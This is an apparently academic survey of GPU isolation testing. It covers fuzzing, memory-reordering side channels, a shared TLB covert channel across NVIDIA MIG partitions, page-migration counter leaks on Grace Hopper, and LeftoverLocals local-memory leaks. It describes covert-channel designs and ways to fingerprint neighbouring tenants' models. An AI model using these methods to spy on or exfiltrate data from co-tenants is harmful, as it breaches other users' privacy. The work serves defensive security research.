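Fuzzing has a longer record with graphics drivers than with the memory isolation of AI accelerators. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) looks back on GraphicsFuzz, a tool that tests GPUs and their drivers with shaders, the small programs that compute images. The tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that its developers tried. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought the company behind the tool in 2018 and used it to add tests to the suite that drivers for Vulkan, a widely used graphics interface, must pass. This helps outsiders' findings last, because a driver with the same bug would no longer pass. However, most of the bugs the paper describes involve a single program misbehaving, and the suite tests whether drivers follow a graphics standard,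 not whether they keep two tenants separate.

Two recent tools with nearly the same name fuzz programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on its GPUs. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, write that fuzzing "remains largely unexplored for GPUs". Their tool measures coverage on both the CPU and the GPU, and they reported 43 bugs, of which developers have fixed 40. *CuFuzz* (2026) translates GPU programs into CPU code and fuzzes the translation. Both tools test GPU software for bugs, on the assumption that the chip itself works correctly. The second could not find a fault in the GPU's MMU, because it runs the translated programs on a CPU.

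*Memory DisOrder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is more closely related to Revizor. Its test relies on the fact that modern processors reorder a program's memory operations when that is faster and the architecture allows it. A short program can detect this reordering. Two memory locations, x and y, both start at zero. One thread writes 1 to x and then 1 to y. A second thread reads y and then x. If it finds 1 in y but 0 in x, at least one thread's operations took effect out of order.

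This reordering is normal and violates no guarantee, but earlier testing found that it happens more often when other parts of the chip are stressing the memory system. Siddens and colleagues turned that observation into a differential test. One process, the listener, runs the small program many thousands of times and counts the reorderings, first while another process is stressing the memory and then while that process is idle. If the counts differ reliably, the listener can tell whether its neighbour is active, which is the one-bit secret in this comparison. The test needs no model of the instructions and no precise clock. The listener only has to start threads and read and write its own memory, which any tenant can do.

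The counts differed on all six processors in the study, which included GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. On Apple's M3 GPU, the researchers built a covert channel that carried up to 16 bits a second with 95% accuracy. At that rate a megabyte would take almost six days, which is too slow to steal a large model. They also trained a classifier that could tell, from the counts alone, which of five common neural network designs another process on the M3 was running. This leaks information about someone else's work, but the attacker would get no useful answer if the design was not on the list.

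On the GPUs, both processes ran under the same operating system. The researchers crossed virtual machine boundaries only on CPUs, and their NVIDIA card was a consumer model, the GeForce RTX 4070. They therefore did not test NVIDIA's claims for vGPU or MIG, although somebody with access to a partitioned GPU could run the same comparison. The researchers also do not know which parts of the hardware cause the reorderings, so a manufacturer would have to find the source of the signal before removing it.

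## NVIDIA's partitioned GPUs: a shared address-translation cache

In November 2023, Zhang and colleagues published what they believe was the first attack to cross a MIG partition. They wanted to test NVIDIA's claim that each instance has separate paths through the entire memory system. NVIDIA had already shown that MIG divides the last-level data cache, the memory controllers, the interconnect ports and the memory buses, so they examined the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which NVIDIA had not listed among the divided components.

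To find out whether MIG divides the TLBs, the researchers had to work out how many there are, how large each one is and which compute units use it. This involved editing a program's page table while the program ran, so they first had to learn the table's format.

### From a 49-bit address to a page

The MMU uses the 49 bits of a GPU virtual address as a series of indexes. The top 2 bits pick one of four entries in the top-level directory. That entry points to a second-level directory, where the next 9 bits pick one of 512 entries. Another 9 bits do the same at the third level, and 8 bits pick one of 256 entries at the fourth.

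Each fourth-level entry covers 2 MB of virtual addresses. For a 2 MB page, the entry gives the page's physical location, and the remaining 21 bits of the virtual address give the position within the page. For smaller pages, the entry holds pointers to two fifth-level tables, one for 64 KB pages and one for 4 KB pages. The 21 bits are then split into a table index and a position within the page, with 5 and 16 bits for a 64 KB page and 9 and 12 bits for a 4 KB page.

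The virtual address 6,619,236, for example, has zero for its first three indexes. Its fourth index is 3, because the address equals 3 × 2,097,152 + 327,780. If entry 3 describes a 2 MB page, the byte is 327,780 bytes into that page. If the address belongs to a 64 KB page, the fifth index is 5, because 327,780 = 5 × 65,536 + 100, and the byte is 100 bytes into the page. If it belongs to a 4 KB page, the fifth index is 80 and the byte is again 100 bytes into the page.

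Managed memory was especially useful for the tests because a tester can choose widely spaced virtual addresses without using much physical memory, and can get large pages when an experiment needs them. The driver starts with 64 KB pages and merges them into a 2 MB page once enough of them are on the GPU, for example 17 of the 32.

### Two marked pages

Zhang and colleagues studied the TLBs by leaving stale translations in them, a method Tatar and colleagues introduced for CPUs in 2022.

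Suppose a tester fills physical page 300 with the number 7 and physical page 301 with the number 9, and maps a virtual page V to page 300. To keep things simple, assume that the GPU has a single TLB and that, when full, it drops the translation that has gone unused the longest. The test has four steps:

1. The program reads V and gets 7. The TLB now holds the translation from V to page 300.
2. The tester changes V's entry in the page table to point to page 301, without clearing the TLB.
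3. The program reads some number of other pages, each of which needs a place in the TLB.
4. The program reads V again.

If the read returns 7, the TLB still holds the old translation; if it returns 9, the TLB has dropped that translation and the MMU has read the page table again. A tester who gets 7 after reading 15 other pages and 9 after reading 16 can conclude that the TLB has 16 entries.

In the second step, the host has to edit the table while a GPU program is running. CUDA has no suitable way to synchronize the two, so the researchers made the GPU program read its clock repeatedly until enough cycles had passed for the edit.

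A tester could skip the edit and time the last read instead. Zhang and colleagues timed 10,000 reads for each case on NVIDIA's A30. Almost all the reads that missed every TLB took more than 1,250 cycles, while those that hit in any TLB took less than 850. Timing can separate a hit from a complete miss, but it is a poor guide to which level supplied the translation because the times for hits at different levels overlap.

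Each read of a marked page gives a yes-or-no result, so the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold. A 9 can only come from the new translation, whereas a slow read might be caused by a data-cache miss or other traffic on the chip. The marked pages do not identify the level directly either, but the tester can design the accesses in the third step so that the result depends on one level.

Earlier studies relied on timing, and Zhang and colleagues found several errors in them. Some had missed the last-level TLB. One had concluded that a TLB merges the translations of 16 neighbouring virtual pages into one entry when their physical pages are also neighbours. Zhang and colleagues rearranged the physical pages by editing the page table, but the 16 translations still occupied one entry. They inferred that each entry in the lower TLBs has 16 fixed places, one for each page in an aligned block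 of virtual addresses, regardless of the pages' physical locations.

The test is grey-box, because a tenant cannot choose physical pages or edit the page table and so could not have run that experiment. Besides their modified driver, the researchers needed a way to write directly to GPU memory, and they switched off the host's randomization of virtual addresses.

### Mapping the TLBs of six GPUs

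A real GPU has several levels of TLB. If the first level drops an old translation, a lower level may still supply it, and the tester will keep reading 7. The researchers separated the levels by using the GPU's instruction fetches, which also come from memory pages. They wrote jump instructions into data pages to make the GPU fetch instructions from as many pages as they liked.

A program that used only instruction pages needed many of them to force the GPU to use a changed translation. When the program also read many data pages, 16 instruction pages were enough. The data reads had evidently pushed the old translation out of the lower levels without affecting the first level for instructions. The first level must therefore have separate TLBs for instructions and data, while the lower levels hold both kinds of translation.

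To find out which compute units share a TLB, Zhang and colleagues ran one thread on each of two units. One thread accessed few enough pages for their translations to fit in the TLB, and the other accessed far more. If the first thread's translations were evicted, the two units shared that TLB.

They tested six GPUs from two generations, Turing and Ampere. Only the A30 and A100 support MIG.

| TLB level | Turing: GTX 1650, RTX 2080 | Consumer Ampere: RTX 3060, RTX 3080 | Server Ampere: A30, A100 |
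|---|---|---|---|
| First, for instructions and data separately | 16 entries per compute unit | 16 entries per pair of units | 16 entries per pair of units |
| Second | 256 entries per compute unit | 1,024 entries per cluster of units | 2,048 entries per cluster of units |
| Last | 1,024 entries for the whole chip | 2,048 entries for the whole chip | 4,096 entries for the whole chip, in two slices |

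The two lower levels are divided into sets of eight entries, and a formula assigns each virtual page to a set. Each bit of the set number is the exclusive-or (XOR) of several address bits, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. To recover the formula, the researchers used a group of pages just large enough to push a chosen translation out of its set. They flipped one address bit of one page in the group. If the group still pushed the translation out, the formula did not use that bit. They then flipped pairs of the bits that the formula did use. If the page stayed in its set, the two changes had cancelled out, so both bits belonged to the same XOR.

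On the A30 and A100, the researchers concluded that each slice of the last-level TLB has a small extra buffer, shared by all its sets, that keeps up to eight recently evicted translations. It took 16 pages to evict a translation, but sets of 16 entries would have made the TLB about twice as large as the total they had measured. After eight pages from the same set as the translation, pages from certain other sets could also complete the eviction. The researchers inferred this design from the TLB's behaviour, and they could not tell whether the two slices are physically separate or only act that way.

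### The same TLB with partitions switched on

The researchers had made these measurements with MIG off. When they repeated them inside MIG instances, they expected the first two levels to look the same, because each cluster of compute units belongs entirely to one instance. If MIG divided the last level, it should have looked smaller. But measurements inside an instance showed the same properties as those made with MIG off. Experiments with two instances confirmed that accesses in one could push out the other's translations. This was a differential test on a single chip, with MIG off as the reference case.

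On a plain reading, the result contradicts the claim of separate paths through the entire memory system. However, Zhang and colleagues report no case in which an instance used another's translation, and no tenant read another's memory. A tenant could learn only that some of its own translations had disappeared, and therefore that someone else had been using the same part of the TLB.

MIG is also meant to provide predictable speed, and the shared TLB can undermine that too. The researchers wrote a program to depend heavily on the last-level TLB, repeatedly accessing 3,700 widely spaced objects in managed memory. It took 6.34 seconds when its neighbour was quiet and 8.11 seconds, 28% longer, when the neighbour kept sweeping through that TLB. An ordinary program rarely needs the last level once it has warmed up. With 2 MB pages, a second-level TLB on these chips can cover 64 GB (2,048 × 16 ×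 2 MB), and no MIG instance the researchers considered had more than 40 GB of memory.

### A covert channel through the buffers

Ordinary programs use the last-level TLB lightly, so they are hard to spy on through it, but two cooperating programs can use it as a channel with little noise. Zhang and colleagues imagined a victim installing a machine-learning framework that hides a malicious sender, which has access to the victim's model and tries to pass it to a receiver in another MIG instance. Such a channel matters mainly when the sender has no easier way to get the data out, for instance because the victim has blocked its network access.

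Neither program needs special privileges. The receiver keeps reading pages whose translations normally sit in the extra buffers of the two slices. The sender disturbs one slice's buffer to send a 0 and the other's to send a 1, which slows the receiver's reads in that slice. When the sender is silent, neither slice slows down, so the receiver can tell a pause from a 0. Timing works well here because the receiver only has to distinguish a hit from a complete miss.

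In the laboratory, the researchers divided an A30 into two instances and sent 8 KB of random data ten times. The channel carried 31.47 kbit/s with an average error rate of 0.21%, counting missing and extra bits as well as wrong ones. Most errors came from long runs of the same bit, which the receiver miscounted. Adding pauses between bits fixed this, and the fastest error-free transmission ran at 18.04 kbit/s.

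They then ran tests on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. They registered several accounts and managed to place three tenants on a single A100. The receiver and the victim each had a quarter of the GPU, and a third tenant had half. The sender ran inside the victim's instance. The researchers kept the settings they had chosen for the A30. In two of the tests, one tenant was also training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The table shows the results at the fastest setting.

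| Tenant training a network | Rate | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.36 kbit/s | 0.23% |
| The third tenant | 31.30 kbit/s | 0.22% |
| The victim | 25.42 kbit/s | 0.47% |

The third tenant's training made almost no difference because it seldom reached the last-level TLB. The victim's training slowed the channel because the sender had to take turns with it inside the same instance. Sometimes the scheduler switched programs in the middle of a bit, and the receiver then lost the bit or counted it twice. Adding pauses reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

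At 25.42 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key would take about a hundredth of a second to send, and a megabyte a little over five minutes. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 51 days. The channel is therefore a serious threat to small secrets, but it is impractical for stealing a large model unless the sender can compress the model or stay in place for a long time.

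### Recognizing a neighbour's software

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which machine-learning framework an unsuspecting victim was running in another instance. The observer filled the last-level TLB with its own translations and recorded which sets lost some of them during the first 30 seconds of the victim's training. Frameworks load models and data differently at startup, so they leave different patterns of lost translations.

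The experiment covered six frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, on an A30. The researchers collected 100 recordings of each framework while it trained ResNet-50 on one set of images. In cross-validation, a classifier correctly identified the framework in every held-out recording. It was also right every time, without retraining, when the victim used a different network, different images or both.

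The perfect score is limited evidence because the test had only six candidate frameworks, all from their latest official container images. A real victim might run another version or a framework outside the list. Zhang and colleagues call the study preliminary. They suggest that an attacker could use knowledge of the framework to work out which ready-made image a cloud customer has chosen. That could help the attacker plan another attack, but it is much less revealing than the contents of the customer's model.

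### Repairing or living with the shared TLB

MIG could divide the last-level TLB as well, but that would require new hardware. For existing GPUs, Zhang and colleagues built a software defence that runs in a spare MIG instance. It monitors the extra buffers in the same way as the receiver. If it detects too many misses within a certain period, it treats this as a sign of signalling and floods the buffers to obscure the message.

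The prototype disrupted the channel without slowing a neighbour's training, which took about 79 minutes either way. But the provider has to give up an instance it could otherwise rent out, and the constant monitoring uses extra power. A sender might also transmit slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold, although stealing anything large would then take even longer.

The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA said it had opened a ticket for its development team, but the researchers had heard nothing more by the time they published. NVIDIA later assured Jin and colleagues that newer designs would isolate TLBs better, but did not offer a fix for the A30 or A100.

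Other researchers have since treated the shared TLB mainly as a performance problem. In *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran several programs at once in separate instances of a real A100, and the programs ran significantly slower than they did alone. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the last-level TLB, although other resources shared across the chip, such as its power supply, might also contribute. One of the researchers works at NVIDIA, but they rely on Zhang and colleagues for the claim that the TLB is shared, so their paper does not independently confirm it.

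Li and colleagues then studied the problem in a simulator. When three programs that relied heavily on the TLB ran together, their performance fell by 48% on average, while three programs that used it lightly lost almost nothing. The heavy programs kept evicting each other's entries before filling the 16 places in each entry. The proposed remedy, STAR, lets two blocks of virtual addresses share an entry, with eight places each. In simulation it improved performance by 30.2% on average, and it would make the TLB only 1.4% larger.

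These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary programs. The simulated second-level TLB had 128 entries, compared with the 2,048 that Zhang and colleagues measured, and the simulation used only 64 KB pages. The simulated TLB therefore covered 128 MB, while the real one covers 64 GB with 2 MB pages, so the simulated programs must have used the last level far more often.

STAR would not close the covert channel either, because all the instances would still use the same last-level TLB. It might even increase sharing between tenants. STAR pairs blocks from the same program where possible, but if it finds no suitable entry, it can put translations from two different programs into a single entry.

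### What later tests found on Hopper

More recent papers still describe the last-level TLB as shared. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025), for example, lists it among the remaining sources of contention, citing an earlier study. Such citations can make the evidence look broader than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested Ampere chips, but NVIDIA introduced a second generation of MIG in 2022 with the Hopper-generation H100.

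In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested MIG on an H100 and examined the last-level data cache, which Zhang and colleagues had left out. They confirmed that one instance cannot push another's data out of the cache. They then looked for subtler effects with a differential test. They ran a simple counting program in one instance and used NVIDIA's profiler to count its cache requests, first with the other instance idle and then with it busy.

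The count changed when the neighbour launched a GPU program, made certain memory-management calls, or created or removed a context, but not when it performed ordinary reads and writes. The actions that changed it all trigger memory barriers, which make a chip finish some memory operations before it starts others. The barriers affected the cache in both partitions, even though the partitions held separate data.

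Because a cloud tenant may not have access to the profiler, the researchers looked for a trace that an ordinary program could measure, and found that one type of read slows down when a neighbour triggers a barrier. By timing such reads, an attacker can follow the victim's program launches, recognize which language model it is running and estimate how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model receives and produces. As with the TLB, the attacker learns about the victim's activity but cannot read its memory. Gu and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA in June 2025, and NVIDIA lifted its embargo on the finding in October 2025.

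The H100 study shows that dividing a component may not be enough to isolate it, but it does not establish whether Hopper still has a shared last-level TLB. Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested MIG on Grace Hopper and found a different shared component, a set of counters that track memory accesses. They too rely on the 2023 result for the TLB. None of these studies tested the TLB on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

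A customer with two instances on one of these newer GPUs could test whether they share a TLB by having one instance sweep through a large number of pages while the other timed its own reads. If the sweep reliably pushed out the second instance's translations, and the tester had ruled out other causes of delay, the TLB would be shared. If the read times didn't change, the TLB might be divided, or NVIDIA might have changed its size or the formula that assigns pages to sets, so that the sweep no longer reached the right entries. To distinguish these cases, the tester would first have to map the new TLB, which again means modifying the driver on a machine of their own.

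## Grace Hopper: shared page-migration counters

MIG divides a GPU's own memory, but on some newer machines GPU programs also make heavy use of the host's memory. NVIDIA's GH200, or Grace Hopper, joins a 72-core processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. In *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024) tested one with 96 GB of GPU memory and 480 GB of host memory. A tenant whose model doesn't fit on the GPU can leave part of it in host memory.

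Tenants with small partitions have the most reason to do this. According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), the smallest MIG instance on this GPU has 11 GiB of usable memory. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 13 GiB for its weights alone, and more as the text it processes gets longer.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues tested whether MIG also separates the hardware that manages this use of host memory, and found that it does not. They released the results in October 2026 as *PAGE404*, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has accepted for 2027. NVIDIA does not consider the finding a security issue.

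### How a page moves to the GPU

The GH200 has two kinds of page table. The GPU's own table covers memory that programs allocate on the GPU through CUDA. The operating system's table, which is in host memory, covers memory that programs request from the operating system. When a GPU thread reads memory requested from the operating system, the GPU uses the Address Translation Service to get any translation it lacks from the operating system's table, then reads the host memory directly.

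Schieffer and colleagues measured these reads from host memory at 375 GB/s, about a ninth of the 3.4 TB/s they measured from the GPU's own memory. Moving heavily used pages to GPU memory therefore speeds up access to them. Counters in the GPU record how often it accesses each region of host memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the GPU writes a notification to a buffer and interrupts the processor. The driver then copies the 64 KB page to GPU memory while the GPU program keeps running.

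A program can tell when its page has moved because reads from that page become much faster. This requires no special privileges, so a tenant can use its own pages to observe the counters.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues first tested which memory accesses the counters record. When a program read addresses 32 bytes or more apart, the page moved after 256 reads. When the addresses were 16 bytes apart, it moved after 512 reads, because every second read came from the GPU's cache. The counters therefore record only the accesses that reach host memory.

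### Stopping two reads short

The main experiment used two processes. The first read a target page 254 times, two short of the 256 reads needed to move it, and paused. The second process then read M other pages, each fewer than 256 times, before the first process read its target twice more. If the target still had its counter, the count would reach 256 and the target would move. If the GPU had given that counter to one of the other pages, the target's count would have restarted and the target would not move.

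The researchers ran this test with the two processes on an undivided GPU and then in separate MIG instances. They had earlier run a version in which one process did everything. In all three cases, migration began to fail when M reached about 360 to 380.

The results with MIG matched those without it, which suggests that MIG instances share the counters. If each instance had its own, the second process could not have taken the target's counter however many pages it read, and migration would have succeeded at every value of M. The matching results also suggest that MIG does not limit how many counters one instance can take, since a limit should have changed the number of pages needed.

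The tester has to stop waiting at some point and could mistake a delayed migration for a failed one. But the normal delay is only 20 to 30 further reads, while a page that has lost its counter needs another 256. In a later experiment, the researchers kept reading until the page moved, which distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers also tested whether the GPU assigns counters by virtual address. If it did, turning off virtual address randomization should have made the results the same on every run. The results still varied, so they concluded that the assignment depends on physical addresses, which the operating system chooses anew for each run.

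To map the counters in detail, the researchers had to modify NVIDIA's open-source driver. A tester needs to use the same physical pages repeatedly, but when a page moves to the GPU, the operating system reclaims its place in host memory and may give it a different one when it returns. The modified driver kept the original place free and put the page back there.

With this grey-box set-up, they found 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory, and three XORs of address bits determine the set, much as in the TLBs. When a set is full, the GPU reassigns the counter with the lowest count if that count is below 7. Otherwise, it reassigns the least recently used one. The first test needed well over 256 pages, probably because pages in the same 2 MB region share a counter and randomly placed pages do not spread evenly over the sets.

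The counts can also persist after the program that produced them exits. A program read a page 128 times, exited, restarted, and read the same physical page another 128 times. The page moved if another program had kept the GPU in use throughout, but stayed if the GPU had been idle between runs, because the driver clears the counters when a program starts on an idle GPU.

### One channel in the hardware, another in the driver

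The receiver turns the counters into a covert channel by repeating the test for every bit. It brings a page close to the threshold, waits, and completes the last few reads. The sender transmits a 1 by reading enough pages to take over the receiver's counter, so the receiver's page stays in host memory. It transmits a 0 by doing nothing, and the page moves.

Without the modified driver, the sender and receiver need another way to find pages whose counters belong to the same set. The researchers used huge pages, which on this system are 512 MB of contiguous physical memory. Each contains 256 regions of 2 MB, which map to all 256 counters, 32 in each set. A program with one huge page can therefore fill any set, although it does not know the set's number. The sender does not need the number if it fills all eight sets.

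In tests with 10,000 random bits, the channel carried about 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors. Using two sets at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits a second and the errors to roughly 5%. Both rates are well below the 31,000 bits a second that Zhang and colleagues reached through the shared TLB.

The second channel comes from the driver that all the containers use, which handles every migration, so it does not depend on the counters being shared. Migrations can be delayed because the driver puts migration notices in the same queue as GPU page faults and sometimes has to wait for locks held by other operations, such as allocating or freeing memory. The receiver measures the delay by counting how many reads it can make after reaching the threshold before its page moves. The sender lengthens the delay by triggering migrations of its own. When the channel worked, it carried about 8,100 bits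 a second with 4% errors, but it worked in only about half of the runs because the researchers could not control how busy the driver was.

The two channels would need separate fixes. NVIDIA could give each MIG instance its own group of counters, but the instances would still depend on one driver. NVIDIA's vGPU software gives each tenant its own driver, but the manager program on the host still serves all of them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the delays would be observable through that manager. They cite a related attack, MIGraine, that uses page faults to observe other MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

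### Recognizing programs and counting tokens

An observer can use both channels to learn about a victim that is not cooperating. The researchers recorded each of the programs below about 100 times from another MIG instance and trained classifiers on the recordings.

| What the victim ran | What the observer measured | Number of candidates | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | Driver delays | 25 | 94% |
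| Language models | Driver delays | 20 | 94% |
| Benchmarks on the host processor | Driver delays | 25 | 89% |
| Small GPU programs using host memory | Lost counters | 10 | 95% |

As with the TLB study, the observer only had to choose from a known list. For the language models, the researchers also ran a harder test, in which they trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and applied it to a rented Lambda GH200 machine that had different driver and CUDA versions. It identified the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. An attacker could therefore train a classifier on one machine and use it on another, though it would make a fair number of mistakes.

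The result for lost counters applies to fewer victims, because a program that keeps its data on the GPU never uses the counters. The researchers therefore altered all ten programs to use ordinary host memory.

The benchmarks that ran on the host processor did not use the GPU. The researchers attribute the leak to a lock that the driver must acquire before it can move a page, and that a program holds while it changes its own memory map. But each process has its own lock, so the lock does not explain why one tenant would delay another's migration. Competition for processor time or memory bandwidth might be the cause. MIG divides only the GPU, so this leak provides little evidence about MIG.

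The researchers also estimated how much text a language model had processed. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 20 prompts, one at a time. The driver delays show a recognizable pattern when the program shuts down, which happens later when the answer is longer. The researchers used the time of that pattern to estimate the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Most of the totals were between about 20 and 150.

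This error would probably be larger on a commercial service. The test recordings seem to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings. The model also took about a third of a second per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens is about 1.5 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a server producing 100 tokens a second, the estimate would be off by about 150 tokens. Commercial servers also tend to process many users' requests together, which would make it harder to time any one of them.

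Observing this takes a lot of memory, because each page can move only once before the observer needs a fresh one. The researchers also skipped every second page to stop the driver from moving neighbouring pages in advance. A 45-second recording with 737,000 samples therefore spans about 90 GB of host memory, almost a fifth of the machine's total. A provider that gave each tenant much less memory would at least make long recordings harder.

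Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that finer measurements are possible. An attacker whose page lies in the same 2 MB region as a victim's page would share its counter. By counting how many more reads it took to reach the threshold, the attacker could estimate the victim's number of accesses to within 5%, but would still not learn the data. The conference reviewers accepted the paper but wrote that recovering a language model's input or output would have made it stronger.

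### Does this break MIG's isolation?

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it did not consider them a security issue. It reasoned that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

NVLink is NVIDIA's family of fast connections, and the name is ambiguous on this machine. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) distinguishes NVLink, which connects separate GPUs, from NVLink-C2C, which connects the processor and GPU inside a GH200. If NVIDIA meant the connections between GPUs, its point has little to do with an attack inside one module. If it meant NVLink-C2C, it was in effect saying that mutually distrusting tenants never share a GH200, in which case the attack would have no victim.

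The researchers answer that their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection, and that on machines with several GH200 modules, tenants on different modules could still delay each other through the driver. The first point is reasonable, because neither channel depends on traffic over the link, and they found that the driver's work accounted for most of the migration delay. But they report no experiment with tenants on different modules, so the second point is still a prediction.

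NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is fair, since no tenant read another's memory and the most detailed result was an approximate token count. But NVIDIA has promised more than the secrecy of memory contents. In an early edition of its MIG guide, NVIDIA (2020) told cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". In the sharing test, one client stopped another's page from moving to faster memory, which affects that client's work even if nobody uses it to spy. Shared counters are also hard to reconcile with the current guide's claim of separate paths through the entire memory system, at least on a machine that NVIDIA designed to let GPU programs use host memory too. However, the guide does not list the counters among the parts that MIG divides, so NVIDIA could reply that it never promised to divide them.

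NVIDIA's case is stronger on how people use these machines. Zhang and colleagues tested a service that was already renting out MIG instances, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues used machines they shared with no one, and they name no provider that puts strangers on one GH200. A provider could do so, since NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists up to seven instances on the GH200's GPU. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, the release notes for a recent driver, also lists the GH200 for device passthrough, which gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. A provider that used passthrough for every tenant would avoid the attack between MIG instances.

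Partitioned virtual machines may become more common on later hardware. The researchers write that vGPU does not support Arm processors such as Grace, but an NVIDIA engineer presented a design for MIG-based vGPU on the next generation, Grace Blackwell, at the virtualization conference KVM Forum (2025).

A change in driver settings may matter more than either side's argument. NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms* describes Coherent Driver-based Memory Management, a mode in which the GPU can still read ordinary host memory but pages no longer move to the GPU. Both published channels require the observer to watch its own pages move, so neither should work in this mode. NVIDIA made the mode the default for certain Kubernetes installations with driver 580.65.06 and is making it the general default with release R615. NVIDIA's stated reasons concern performance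 and memory allocation. In the older mode, for example, Kubernetes containers can by default allocate memory on GPUs the operator has not assigned to them, which NVIDIA describes as "breaking isolation".

NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) Whitepaper* (2025) says that the new mode did not yet support partitioning with MIG or vGPU, but that a future driver would add both. Until then, an operator who wanted MIG on a GH200 had to use the older mode, in which pages still move. The older mode remains available under R615 because some programs depend on migration for speed.

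## Data left behind in GPU local memory

In the tests of MIG, one tenant could learn about another's activity but could not read its data. A simpler test did recover data from other vendors' GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm GPUs, a program could read what another user's program had left in local memory, a small store inside the chip. The two researchers, who worked at the security company Trail of Bits, used the leak to reconstruct a language model's replies to another user.

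### Memory that programs use in turn

Each compute unit in a GPU has its own local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB. It is much faster than the GPU's main memory, so programmers use it to hold copies of values they need repeatedly. NVIDIA calls it shared memory and uses the term "local memory" for something else. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

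An application normally sends the GPU a series of short routines, such as one for each layer of a neural network. GPUs generally finish one routine before starting the next, which may belong to a different user. The next routine gets the same local memory, and the previous routine's values stay there until something overwrites them.

Page tables don't prevent this, because they don't erase memory when it is reassigned. The new routine is allowed to read the local memory it receives, so reading it raises no fault. To protect the previous user's data, the hardware or the driver has to clear the memory before the new routine runs. Operating systems already do this for host memory. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that a process finds zeros when it reads host memory it has never written, but that GPUs gave no such guarantee.

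### A writer and a listener

The test runs two programs, a writer and a listener, in separate processes. The writer repeatedly fills local memory with a marker value, which is 123 in the published example. The listener repeatedly requests as much local memory as the GPU allows, writes nothing to it, and copies its contents to main memory, where the host processor searches for the marker. If the listener reliably finds the marker, data is leaking between the processes. The two programs can belong to different users or run in different containers on a server, or they can be separate apps on a phone.

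Both are ordinary user programs that run through OpenCL, Vulkan or Apple's Metal, which are standard interfaces for GPU calculations and don't normally require special privileges. The test is fully black-box, so Sorensen and Khlaaf could apply it to GPUs from seven vendors without the reverse engineering that Zhang and colleagues had to do first.

The compiler caused most of the difficulty. Reading memory that a program has never written gives an undefined result, so a compiler may delete the reads. It may also delete the writer's stores, because the writer never uses the stored values. The researchers added code to prevent both, largely by trial and error. This matters when the listener reports only zeros, because it could also do so if the compiler had removed its reads.

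### Ruling out false alarms

The marker gives a clear way to tell whether a test passes or fails, and a published rule also applies. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original announcement, notes that the Vulkan specification forbids a GPU's software to break an operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory.

Non-zero values other than the marker are harder to interpret. The listener read such values on three devices with Arm GPUs. Arm examined the output and told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, that the data came from the listener's own process. If Arm is right, a test that treated every non-zero value as a leak would have wrongly reported leaks on all three devices.

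The number 123 is not an ideal marker, because small whole numbers are common in real data. A local memory full of 123s is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a few scattered ones might be. To check, a tester can run the listener without the writer, which should make the marker disappear, and then run both with a different marker, which should change what the listener finds. A marker that varies with its position also helps. *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) used one in a test on NVIDIA GPUs. The test cleared the GPU's memory, then filled an array with a recognizable number plus each value's position, so that any leaked value would reveal where it came from.

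*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for tools that detect memory errors in GPU programs. The benchmark leaves out uninitialized reads of shared memory because its developers could not reliably establish the correct answers. The marker test avoids this problem because the tester only has to determine whether a known value has crossed from one process to another.

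### Results from seven vendors

Sorensen and Khlaaf count 11 devices, but their lists contain the 14 below. They report the amount leaked for only one device. On the others, a single run of the listener can recover no more data than the chip's local memory holds.

| Vendor | GPUs or chips tested | What the listener found | Amount leaked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, Radeon RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | The marker | About 5.5 MB on the RX 7900 XT, not reported for the others |
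| Apple | A12, A14, M2 | The marker | Not reported |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 835, Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | The marker | Not reported |
| Arm | Mali G71, G78, G710 | Other non-zero values | No leak confirmed |
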